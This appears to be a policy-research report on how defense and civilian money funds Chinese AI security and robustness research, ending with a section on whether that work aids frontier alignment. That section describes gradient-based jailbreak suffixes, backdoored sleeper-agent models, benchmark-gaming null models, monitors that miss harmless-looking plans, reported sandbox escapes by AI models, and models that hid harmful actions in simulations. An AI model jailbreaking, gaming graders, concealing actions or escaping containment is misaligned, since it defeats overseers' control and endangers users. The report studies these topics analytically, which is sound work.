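These appear to be two English names for SASTIND's basic defense research program. Neither mentions SASTIND, so a search for the agency's name would miss this paper. The code is more reliable because it stays the same in any translation. JCKY indicates the program, 2021 is presumably the year of the grant, and the remaining characters probably identify the project and the organization leading it.

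The researchers also thanked the National Key R&D Program, a mainly civilian scheme, for two grants, and Shanghai programs for two more. They did not say how much each grant contributed or which part of the work it paid for. They credited a defense program, but it would be wrong to say that the Chinese military paid for the paper, because SASTIND is a civilian agency and four of the five grants came from elsewhere. The paper fits the brain–machine theme in SASTIND's 2018 call, but it is not about AI security.

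A funding line can also hint at where the researchers work. *RAUCA* (2024) presents a camouflage pattern that hides vehicles from object detectors, much like the one from the Academy of Military Sciences. Its acknowledgments list 14 grants, none from a defense program. Two of the grant codes begin with HIT, the initials of Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. Seven other grants are from Shenzhen, where the university has a campus. So the paper probably comes from a university with close defense ties and covers a subject of military interest, but the grants it acknowledges are civilian.

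Another of its funders is the Guangdong Provincial Key Laboratory of Novel Security Intelligence Technologies. The "intelligence" in the name almost certainly means artificial intelligence rather than intelligence gathering.

The English version of a funding line may be incomplete. *对抗样本生成、防御与应用研究综述* (Zhang Jiawei, Wu Hao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language review of adversarial examples, lists six programs in its Chinese funding line but only two in the English version, the National Key R&D Program and the National Natural Science Foundation. The four missing programs are civilian, but a defense grant could be left out in the same way, perhaps only to save space.

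One of the four is an open fund at a state key laboratory for processing the Tibetan language. It has no obvious connection with adversarial examples, which illustrates a common problem: grants are often tied to people more than to projects. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) lists researchers' initials after each grant. One researcher brought several, including one for research based on large scientific facilities, which probably wasn't meant for work on fooling neural networks. Researchers often have to show a funder that its money led to publications, so they have a reason to list a grant even when it contributed little.

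American researchers also take military money for this kind of work. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which presents a way to detect adversarial examples, credits DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office, along with the civilian National Science Foundation. These funders are easy to recognize, but the acknowledgment doesn't show that the military uses the method.

### Laboratories without "defense" in their names

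Many Chinese defense laboratories have English names that are much vaguer than their Chinese ones. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) identified 45 officially designated defense laboratories that had published with American institutions. Most had dropped "defense" or "national defense" from their official English names.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a research body of the US Air Force, keeps a database of such names. According to CASI, the Chinese name of a laboratory at the defense electronics group CETC means "communications countermeasures technology", which covers jamming an enemy's radios. The laboratory's official English name is "Science and Technology on Communication Information Security Control Laboratory", so anyone sorting papers by keyword would probably file its work under information security.

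The odd phrase "Science and Technology on" in a laboratory's English name is a clue that it does defenseRelated work. These laboratories are called "defense science and technology key laboratories" in their full Chinese titles. If a translator drops "defense", the result is something like "Science and Technology on Aircraft Control Laboratory", the usual English name of a laboratory at Beihang and an aviation institute. Other translations are less revealing. For example, the official English name of Nanjing University of Science and Technology's ballistics laboratory is the "National Key Laboratory of Transient Physics".

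Chinese names vary too. CASI lists nearly 20 other names for one electronic-warfare laboratory, and in one of them the letters GF replace *guofang*, the Chinese word for national defense. But initials don't always conceal a defense connection. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits a "GJYC program" in Guangzhou and a "ZJ program" in Guangdong without explaining either. ZJ may stand for Zhujiang, the Pearl River, and both could be local schemes for attracting talent.

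Institutional affiliations can be just as unclear. *Optimization of Communication Signal Adversarial Examples by Selectively Preserving Low-Frequency Components* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists two Beijing institutions, the "Intelligent Game and Decision Lab" and the "China Special Police College". "Game" probably refers to game theory, and the laboratory's name doesn't show who runs it. The college probably belongs to the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission, rather than the ordinary police.

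This paper's subject is closer to military work than the addresses listed on it suggest. The researchers attacked models that recognize how a radio signal carries information, which an army might use to identify enemy transmissions. They split the disturbance that each attack adds to the signal into low- and high-frequency parts, found that the models relied mainly on low frequencies, and kept only as much of the low-frequency part as the attack needed. For four common attacks, including Tsinghua's momentum attack, this reduced the average size of the disturbance by 56% to 62%, and the attacks succeeded at least as often as before.

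### A sample of 18 papers

The 18 papers date from 2023 to 2026. Seventeen came from searches of the preprint site arXiv, and the Chinese review came from a web search. The searches combined terms for attacks, backdoors and robustness with the usual wording of acknowledgments and the names of defense programs. Two other papers were dropped because they had no legible Chinese funders.

Five of the papers deal with backdoors: *DLP* (2023), *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), *Authority Backdoor* (2025) and *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025).

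Four of the papers are about object detectors: *RAUCA*, *NumbOD* (2024), *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) and *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023).

Three papers study how to make attacks transfer better between models: *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) and *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

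Another four papers measure, explain or remove adversarial perturbations: *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (2023) and *SDM* (2026). The Chinese review and *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) are surveys.

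| Funder | Papers naming it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | 17 |
| Provincial, city and other regional programs, including Hong Kong's | 15 |
| National Key R&D Program | 8 |
| Universities, including central-government money that they distribute | 6 |
| Key laboratories | At least 4 |
| Companies, through joint programs with universities | 2 |
| China Postdoctoral Science Foundation | 2 |
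| Defense programs | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 18 because most papers have several funders. *SDM* acknowledges one grant, while the Chinese review acknowledges 17.

Six of the 17 papers that name the National Natural Science Foundation cite at least one joint-fund grant, which has a number beginning with U. Together they cite 12 different joint-fund grants, and none of the acknowledgments identifies the foundation's partner, which could be a defense company such as CETC. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* lists only two such grants and a center that Tsinghua runs with the German company Bosch. Joint-fund grants should be counted as of unknown origin, not as civilian, until somebody looks up the partners in the foundation's records.

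One of the two grants, U19B2034, also appears in *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, which has Tsinghua funding too. Measuring funding by counting papers would therefore count this grant twice. Neither paper mentions the CMC's defense innovation special zone, which funded the Tsinghua project on human-machine operations. But two papers published five years after the university's vice president described that project are weak evidence that the CMC's money never reached this kind of research.

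The sample cannot show what share of Chinese AI security research has defense funding, because the searches selected papers by subject and funding. They did not select by employer, and the funding lines point to one of the Seven Sons and several civilian universities but identify no PLA institution, so the sample provides little evidence about military laboratories. The searches also could not include grant codes, so they would have missed a paper whose only sign of defense money was a number beginning with JCKY or JCJQ.

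Even a random sample of 18 papers would leave a lot of doubt. If 10% of all such papers named a defense grant, the chance that none of the 18 did would be 0.9^18, or about 15%.

### From named grants to the real share

Suppose that somebody examined every open Chinese paper on AI security and found that 10% named a defense grant. All the figures in this example are invented. The true share of papers with defense money depends on how many of the researchers who had such money acknowledged it:

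true share = share naming a defense grant / disclosure rate

If 10% of papers acknowledge defense money, the true share that received it depends on how many of the funded papers disclose it. The true share is 10% if all of them do, 20% if half do, and 50% if only one in five does. The same count could therefore mean that defense money is a minor source of funding or that it supports half the field.

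Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often papers in this field disclose their defense or national-security funding. The rate could be estimated by taking a funder's own list of papers from its projects and checking how many name the grant. If 20 out of 50 did, the disclosure rate would be 40%. If 10% of all papers in the field acknowledged such funding, the share that actually received it would then be about 25%. But a funder that publishes such a list is probably more open than most, so the real disclosure rate might be lower and the true share higher.

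The formula also leaves out papers that are never published. Suppose 200 of 1,000 open papers had defense money, a share of 20%. If laboratories also wrote 300 classified papers, all with defense money, the share across all papers would be 500 out of 1,300, or 38%.

Other errors make defense money look more important than it is. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 open papers name a defense grant, but each also names four civilian grants, and all five contributed equally. Defense money then paid for the equivalent of 20 papers, or 2% of the research, even though 10% of the papers mention it. The true share would be even lower if researchers listed some of the defense grants only to satisfy a funder.

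Seventeen of the 18 papers in the sample are in English, and many international databases cover Chinese journals poorly. If researchers publish defense-funded work mainly in Chinese, a count based on English papers will be too low. An acknowledgment may also reflect a funding decision made years earlier. *DLP* came out in May 2023 with a Hainan grant whose number suggests that it dates from 2019. Papers from 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to what defense agencies are funding now.

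### What each kind of evidence can prove

Acknowledgments are easier to interpret alongside other records, each of which answers a somewhat different question.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grant acknowledgment | The researchers credited a program with supporting the paper | How much it paid, for which part, and whether other funders are missing |
| Affiliation | A researcher had a connection with an institution | Who paid for the work |
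| Laboratory list | The compilers identified a laboratory as part of the defense system | What a particular researcher there works on |
| Contract notice | A buyer chose a supplier for a particular job | Whether the work succeeded or led to a paper |
| Patent | An applicant sought rights to an invention, usually with a detailed description | Who paid for it, and whether anyone built or used it |

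For PLA researchers, affiliation is often the best evidence of defense support. The Academy of Military Sciences' survey, for example, acknowledges two civilian grants. Acknowledgments are much more informative for professors at Beihang or Tsinghua.

Laboratory lists help to decode grant acknowledgments, but they contain guesses. CASI marks some names as only presumed to belong to the same laboratory, and it treats two entries in ASPI's database as probably one organization. A compiler wrote beside China Medical University that they were unsure why it was on the list. Stoff and colleagues could not establish how the government decides which laboratories to designate as defense laboratories. They also found that many others do defense research without the title, so a laboratory's absence from such a list does not prove that it is civilian.

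Contracts are the strongest evidence that a military buyer wanted something, but their award notices are brief and hard to connect with papers. If a team at Beijing Jiaotong University published a paper on uncertainty in reinforcement learning, the topic would match the university's PLA contract, but that wouldn't show that the team worked on the contract unless the paper mentioned it or the award notice named the team.

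Patents describe inventions in more detail than contract titles do. Beihang's patent application for using DeepSeek in drone swarms shows what the university wanted to protect, but not whether the PLA asked for the invention.

When researchers do name a defense grant, the acknowledgment is still fairly convincing evidence of that funding. They have little reason to invent a grant, particularly in English, where it may put off foreign partners.

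## Does defense money explain China's emphasis on security and robustness?

Defense money is probably one cause of China's emphasis on robustness, but there is little public evidence that it is the main one. Chinese researchers' share of influential work on attacking AI is about the same as their share of machine learning as a whole, while their share of other AI safety research is much smaller. American defense agencies fund robustness research too, but American companies and donors also pay for other kinds of safety research, and China has had few such funders.

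### How strong is the emphasis?

The clearest early evidence comes from the 2022 study that Toner and Acharya wrote for CSET. They started from a map that groups scientific papers by their citations. They searched it for groups of AI papers that used safety terms, checked samples by hand, and kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total:

| Area | Clusters | Papers worldwide | China's position |
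|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Rapid growth from 2018 to 2020, but still clearly behind the United States |
| Interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) | 2 | 5,004 | Far behind the United States, with the European Union a close second |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | Strong growth from 2015 to 2019; third, behind the United States and the European Union |

Reward learning is the closest of the three to alignment, but much of the work in those clusters aimed to make robots respond better to individual users. The study also covers only research from before ChatGPT.

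The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, later used a much broader definition of AI safety that includes security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. About 30% had an author at an American organization, and 12% had one at a Chinese organization. In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, China's share was also 12%, but the American share was 40%. Both counts are estimates and leave out articles published only in Chinese.

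These figures don't show whether Chinese researchers specialize in attacks on AI. For that, their share of such research has to be compared with their share of machine learning in general. ASPI's *AUKUS RELEVANT TECHNOLOGIES* (2023), named after the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has both figures. The table adds ETO's figures for AI safety. All three rows cover only the most-cited 10% of papers:

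| Field | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, 2018–2022 | 33.2% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial AI, 2018–2022 | 30.9% | 25.1% |
| AI safety, broadly defined, 2018–2023 | 18% | 44% |

Dividing a country's share of adversarial AI by its share of machine learning measures how much it specializes in adversarial AI. A ratio above 1 means the country does more in the field than its size in machine learning would suggest. The ratio is 0.93 for China (30.9 / 33.2) and 1.40 for the United States (25.1 / 17.9), so by this measure only the United States specialized in adversarial AI.

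China's share of influential safety research was much lower, at 18%. ASPI divides the credit for a paper among its authors, while ETO counts a paper for every country that has an author on it. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because ETO's method tends to raise each country's share. A bigger problem is that ASPI's category, "adversarial AI – reverse engineering", doesn't match robustness exactly.

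If these figures are roughly right, robustness stands out in Chinese safety research partly because there is so little of the rest.

China has since taken the lead in most of the technologies that ASPI tracks. According to ASPI's *Our Reports*, it led in 57 of 64 in 2019–2023, up from three in 2003–2007, and adversarial AI was not among the seven that the United States still led. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, from March 2026, puts China ahead in 69 of 74. A Chinese lead in adversarial AI therefore needs no special military explanation.

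The emphasis has also changed since large language models arrived. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, collected Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Alignment was the most common topic, robustness was still well represented, and interpretability was scarce. The report defined "alignment" broadly, including work such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge. It also left out most research on smaller models, so it would exclude a typical paper about hiding a car from a camera.

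The two things to explain are why Chinese safety research leaned toward robustness before the era of chatbots and why so little of it has been about interpretability.

### How defense money could have caused it

A funder can shape a field most directly by choosing its topics. If the military offers grants for detectors that camouflage can't fool, and nobody offers grants for understanding neural networks, more researchers will work on detectors. But the open defense calls contain very little about protecting AI models. Secret calls may contain more, but they are less likely to lead to the open papers that CSET, ETO and ASPI counted.

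Defense institutions also employ researchers. The camouflage group at the Academy of Military Sciences and the chatbot group at NUDT add to China's total, though nobody has counted how much such groups contribute. ASPI's figures allow a rough check because they include fields of obvious military interest. In electronic warfare, NUDT was the world's leading institution, and China produced 46.5% of the influential papers, compared with 14.3% for the second-placed country. In detecting and tracking hypersonic weapons, Northwestern Polytechnical University led, and China's share was 73.3%.

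In adversarial AI, by contrast, the leading institution was the University of California, and China was less than six percentage points ahead of the United States. This suggests that defense institutions have shaped adversarial AI less than they have shaped electronic warfare. This is only a rough check, because seven of the top ten institutions were Chinese and some could be defense universities. ASPI's summary does not name them.

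Defense money could also have a slower, harder-to-trace effect by training researchers. A professor with a defense grant takes on doctoral students, who learn to build attacks and then make careers of it. Years later, they may publish from a civilian university with civilian money, and their papers won't mention the original grant.

The Tsinghua project funded by the CMC's special zone was large enough to affect China's emphasis on security and robustness. Its 100 million yuan would pay for 500 papers if each cost 200,000 yuan, which is only a guess. By comparison, CSET's three robustness clusters contained 6,154 papers worldwide. But it is not known how much of the money, if any, went to research on attacks.

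Defense officials may also prefer research on attacks because the results are easy to measure. An official can see that one attack succeeds twice as often as another without understanding gradients. The 2022 pre-research list set performance targets for its topics, and Tsinghua's vice president mentioned contest victories when describing the university's military work. But civilian reviewers and university presidents also like clear numbers, so this preference would exist without the army.

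### Other explanations

Interest in robustness research grew worldwide. CSET's robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and began to expand faster about two years later. From 2018 to 2020, output rose quickly in the United States as well as in China, and the PLA is very unlikely to have caused the American growth.

Research on adversarial examples suited students who needed to publish, because they could download a standard set of images and a few trained models, change an existing attack, and compare its success rate with last year's. Interpretability has no agreed score, and two researchers can disagree about whether an explanation of a model is right. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. This could have affected China more strongly if its universities and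 funders put more weight on the number of papers, but none of the studies tested that.

Fashion explains the growth of robustness research better than it explains China's weakness in interpretability. China may look weak in interpretability partly because Europe is strong in it. Toner and Acharya think the EU's 2016 data-protection law may have encouraged European interpretability research, because it appeared to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. China adopted a somewhat similar right in its 2021 privacy law. Three years later, Concordia AI still found little Chinese work on interpreting frontier models, but it didn't count research on smaller models, which it noted makes up much of the field.

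Chinese researchers also had a commercial reason to study attacks. In the late 2010s, Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii were among the world's leaders in face recognition, and shoppers in China could pay by looking at a camera. Anyone who could fool the camera with a mask or patterned glasses could steal money. The Tsinghua group tested its attacks on a commercial face-recognition system, and RealAI, a company that grew out of the university, works on protecting such systems. Commercial demand fits the timing of the research and its focus on images well, but it isn't entirely separate from state security, because the police were major customers for face recognition.

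Cybersecurity departments were growing at the same time. China made cybersecurity a top-level academic discipline in 2015, and in 2017 it selected seven universities to build model cybersecurity schools. People trained in such departments look for a flaw, exploit it and fix it, and they can easily apply the same approach to a neural network. One of CSET's robustness clusters covered both attacks on models and the use of AI for ordinary cybersecurity. These schools also have some overlap with defense, since the seven universities included Beihang and the PLA's Information Engineering University.

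Regulators have also pushed researchers toward security, but mostly later. *The State of AI Safety in China* found that the safety projects of influential industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for AI models. Their concerns included data leaks and hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact). According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority.

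Beihang researchers who test chatbots against the TC260 standard are responding to these concerns, so regulation helps to explain recent work on chatbots. It does not explain the earlier boom in adversarial examples, such as the toy cars that researchers painted in 2021, because China's rules for generative AI date from 2023.

Some of the regulators' influence comes from the security services. *AI Safety in China #26* lists the leaders of an AI safety standards group that first met in March 2026. The chair is the director of Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory. One of the four vice-chairs is from the police ministry's Third Research Institute, and another is from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, the testing body linked to the Ministry of State Security. Security agencies can steer research without funding it by helping to write the standards that companies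 have to meet, so looking only for defense money would miss this influence.

The standards bodies also consider other risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes a January 2025 TC260 draft that planned standards on loss of control and alignment. The newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had also flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

Finally, civilian money may be enough to explain the emphasis. Nearly all the AI security papers in the sample acknowledge funding from the National Natural Science Foundation. If a civilian foundation readily funds such work, researchers have reason to pursue it without military funding. However, the acknowledgments may leave out defense money, and the foundation may itself favor topics that the government considers important for national security.

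The worldwide fashion is probably the strongest of these explanations for the years before chatbots, because it accounts for the timing in both countries. Face recognition and the growth of cybersecurity departments would have added to its effect in China.

### The American comparison

The Pentagon also pays for research on adversarial examples. In 2019 DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program. It funded universities and companies to study why models are vulnerable, develop defenses that work against many kinds of attack, and build tools to test those defenses. Defense funding therefore accompanied a strong research record in adversarial AI in the United States, as it may have in China.

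But the United States also led the world in interpretability and reward learning, probably in part because other organizations were paying for this research. Google was among the largest producers of AI safety articles in ETO's count for 2018 to 2023, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have had their own alignment teams. Open Philanthropy, a large American donor, has funded alignment researchers at universities and nonprofits.

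These private organizations also influenced how researchers measure the field. Toner and Acharya took their three categories from an article by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and from a list of research topics for an Open Philanthropy fellowship. The categories are reasonable, but a search based on them may be better at finding the kinds of research those organizations wanted than other kinds.

China has had much less private money of this kind. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites an essay by Nick Corvino, who wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Chinese charities support science, and donations for scientific research came to 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in 2023, but nobody has published the share that went to AI safety. Foreign donors face legal obstacles, because a foreign nonprofit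 must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner and send the money through the partner's bank account.

Chinese AI companies have not visibly filled the gap. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study of 857 models from nine leading companies by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 models, and only nine had a result by the day of release. This evidence is indirect because the companies may have tested models privately, and testing a product is different from funding research.

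A hypothetical example shows how a lack of funding from companies and donors could produce the Chinese pattern. Suppose that in each of two countries, defense agencies fund 100 papers on robustness, and civilian agencies fund another 100 on robustness and 100 on other safety topics. Robustness makes up 200 of 300 papers in each country, or 67%. If companies and donors in one country then fund 200 papers on alignment, robustness falls to 200 of 500 papers there, or 40%. The other country now appears to emphasize robustness, even though defense agencies fund the same number of papers in both.

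This fits the figures from ASPI and ETO better than the explanation that the PLA pushed Chinese researchers into adversarial AI. But the United States and China differ in many other ways, including their universities, companies and laws, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of funding.

Recent growth in China also shows that safety research doesn't depend on private donors. *The State of AI Safety in China* counted an average of six papers a month on frontier AI safety for most of 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following half year. Concordia AI later counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes. Of the 28 main research groups, 20 were at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab helped write about a tenth of the papers. Universities and the state can evidently support this work, so the lack of private money explains the older pattern better than it predicts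 what Chinese researchers will do next.

### What would settle the question

The best test would compare researchers who won a defense grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have been similar before the decision, so the grant would probably explain a later difference in what they studied.

Suppose that robustness made up 20% of both grant winners' and near-winners' papers beforehand, and that five years later it makes up 35% of the winners' papers and 32% of the near-winners'. The grant would account for only 3 percentage points of the winners' increase. If a fifth of Chinese safety researchers had such grants, defense money would have raised the national share by 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 points, which would be very little of a 15-point gap between China and the United States. If half the researchers had grants and each grant raised its recipient's share by 20 points,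 defense money would account for 10 of the 15 points. These calculations leave out the longer-term effects of training students.

Such a study would need lists of rejected applicants, which defense agencies are unlikely to release. A weaker version could compare researchers' papers from before and after they first acknowledged a defense grant. If their interest in robustness was already growing before the grant, the money probably followed the interest. Undisclosed grants would make this harder, because some researchers in the comparison group would have defense money too.

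It would be easier to start with civilian funding. The National Natural Science Foundation publishes the titles of many of its grants, so a researcher could count how many concern robustness, interpretability and alignment in each year since 2015. If robustness dominated these grants before the military's programs began, defense money could not have started the trend. If a Chinese funder opened a large program for alignment or interpretability, and many researchers who now work on adversarial examples quickly applied, that would suggest they had lacked money for other topics.

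## Does this research build the capacity to align frontier AI?

Some of this research does, mainly by training people to break models and by supplying methods for testing whether a chatbot's safeguards hold. It contributes much less to the central problem of alignment, which is whether a model has learned the goal its developers intended. Most Chinese work on that problem is done at civilian universities and state-backed laboratories, and no known public document shows the defense system paying for it.

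### What carries over from images to language

Jailbreaks that a computer finds automatically descend directly from attacks on image classifiers. The main difference is that an attacker can't add 0.002 to a word. Zou and colleagues solved this in *Universal and transferable adversarial attacks on aligned language models* (2023) by adding a string of near-nonsense to a forbidden request and searching for the string that makes a compliant opening most likely:

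minimize −log P("Sure, here is" | request + string)

If the string has 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model's vocabulary has 32,000, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to change a single token. The gradient narrows these to a shortlist of promising swaps. The attacker tests a few hundred, keeps the best one and starts again. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, lists this attack and a later one that adds momentum to the search. The Tsinghua group similarly added momentum to image attacks in 2017.

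Developers can use the same methods to test their own models. *JailBench* (2025), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, uses a language model to generate new jailbreaks from a few successful ones, so the test doesn't depend on a fixed list of prompts that developers could train their models to refuse.

Defenses have carried over less well. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defenses for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had usually reported rates close to zero. Defenses for image models had failed in the same way years earlier.

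Research on backdoors is relevant to a more worrying possibility, a model that behaves well in tests and badly when nothing suggests a test. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, as it would a backdoor in an image model. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that a group from Peking University and WeChat AI has also planted backdoors in language-model agents that shop online and use software tools.

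Finding an unknown trigger is harder in language. A three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 125 trillion sequences. In alignment, nobody has planted a trigger, so there may be no exact phrase to find.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested how well people can find a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send it questions failed. Some of the successful teams' tools came from interpretability, the area where Chinese safety research has been weakest.

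Adversarial training also has a counterpart in language models. The developer collects prompts that got past the safeguards, pairs them with refusals and trains the model again on those pairs. As with images, this can make the model worse at its ordinary work, because it may start refusing harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it refuses about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it receives.

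Two Chinese papers from early 2025, both described by Concordia AI, present defenses meant to avoid this drawback by working inside the model. X-Boundary, mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Lab, separates the model's internal representations of harmful and safe content more sharply, so that fewer harmless requests are treated as harmful. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that certain components of image-and-text models respond to unsafe prompts before the model answers. A simple detector that reads those components cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to under 5%. Both results are promising, but Nasr and colleagues broke many earlier defenses that had also looked promising.

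Adversarial training can also hide a problem. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to misbehave whenever a certain marker appeared. It then found prompts that produced the same misbehavior without the marker, and trained the models not to misbehave on them. Afterward, the models behaved well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the marker appeared. The training had mostly taught them to recognize the marker more precisely.

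Formal verification, which NUDT researchers tested on small collision-avoidance networks, transfers least well to frontier AI. Each of those networks has 300 hidden units, while a large language model has billions of parameters. Verification also requires a mathematically precise rule to check. An engineer can write "never turn faster than 10 degrees per second" as a limit on a network's output, but nobody knows how to do the same for "never deceive the user".

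Monitoring a system while it runs is more adaptable, because checking each action doesn't require understanding the whole model. The Beihang guardrail for household robots works this way. In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Civilian groups are building some of the tools. *AI Safety in China #26* lists a security framework from Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group, and an auditing tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute, both for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

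An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, which makes monitoring difficult. A monitor that stops one in every 1,000 harmless steps will interrupt about 39% of 500-step tasks, and its users may switch it off. A looser monitor may miss a plan whose steps each look harmless.

Containment has also failed without any enemy tampering with a model's inputs. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test exploited a security flaw to get out of their isolated environment, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The Straits Times reported that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

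### From traffic signs to chatbots

Researchers have moved between the two fields more easily than some of the methods have. Xianglong Liu's group at Beihang studied stickers on traffic signs, then camouflaged cars, and later jailbreaks, tests of DeepSeek's models and robots that receive dangerous orders. *Dual intention escape*, one of the jailbreak papers that *SoK* lists, has seven authors, three of whom (Jiakai Wang, Zixin Yin and Liu) had also worked on the 2021 camouflage that draws a model's attention away from a car. Liu's disclosed funding is civilian.

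Tsinghua's group followed a similar path. After the momentum attack, it tested Google's Bard and other chatbots with altered images. *The State of AI Safety in China* also describes the group using a virtual team of chatbots to attack systems of cooperating agents. No known acknowledgment connects the military's project at Tsinghua to the group's work on language models.

Tianyu Pang, who co-wrote the momentum paper, moved to Sea AI Lab, a company laboratory in Singapore, and worked there on fooling language models that grade other language models. Researchers who change topics may also move abroad, so training them in China doesn't guarantee that China keeps their skills.

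These careers show that people who learned to attack image models can quickly move to useful safety research on language models. Most of them went into jailbreaks, the closest subject, where the work is still to find an input that makes a model fail. It is less clear that they have an advantage in other parts of alignment. The camouflage group at the Academy of Military Sciences, which has the clearest link to the military, is not known to have made a similar move.

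A computing cluster used to train image detectors can also run tests on a language model, if the cluster is large enough. But no public record shows a defense laboratory reassigning its computers to alignment.

### A robust model with the wrong goal

Robustness research takes a model's goal as given, so it can miss a model that learned the wrong goal, such as the sycophantic AI that *PLA Daily* warned about.

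Suppose an army trains a model to write intelligence estimates, and officers score each estimate out of 10. They give a 9 to estimates that confirm their expectations and a 4 to those that contradict them. The evidence supports their expectations 60% of the time. A model that follows the evidence will average 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7. A model that always agrees with the officers will average 9, so training favors it, although it contradicts the evidence 40% of the time.

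An enemy now alters the satellite images that both models receive. Some of the altered images mislead the model that follows the evidence, but none affect the agreeable model, because it ignores the images. If the testers measure how often an attack changes a model's answer, the agreeable model gets a perfect score. Its fault comes from the officers' scores, which the enemy never touched, so this test doesn't detect it.

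In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that gives every question the same reply, designed to exploit the language model doing the grading. It got an adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used test of chatbots. The null model was useless, even though no change to a question could alter its answer.

The experiment also suggests a reply to the objection. Developers often use one model to score another's answers during training:

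maximize, over π, the average of r(x, π(x))

Here x is a request, π(x) is the model's answer and r is the score. This has the same form as an attack on an image classifier, except that the training process replaces the attacker. Suppose one answer deserves a 7 and gets a 7, while another deserves a 3 but gets a 9 by mistake. Training will push the model toward the second answer, just as an attacker alters an image until the classifier mislabels it. Researchers who know how to find such mistakes can fix the grader before training exploits them, and experience with adversarial examples may help alignment most in this way.

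However, somebody still has to know that the second answer deserves only a 3. Anyone can see that a photograph shows a truck, but people checking a long mathematical proof or a military plan from a very capable model may not be able to tell whether it is good.

Chinese researchers do work on this problem, but their methods draw little on work on image attacks. Concordia AI describes a 2025 paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the internet company Xiaohongshu in which people judge a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. People often found this easier and more accurate, but the AI models in the study were poor at critiquing their own work this way. Researchers at Alibaba had two strong models debate each other and used the arguments to help a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

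*Nuclear Deployed* (2025), another paper in Concordia AI's collection, tested 12 language models in 14,400 simulated decisions, in scenarios such as wars and pandemics. Many models took harmful actions without any malicious prompt and then tried to conceal them. Models that were better at reasoning often did worse. This work is closer to alignment research than almost anything in the known defense-funded literature, but it came from two civilian institutions, Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

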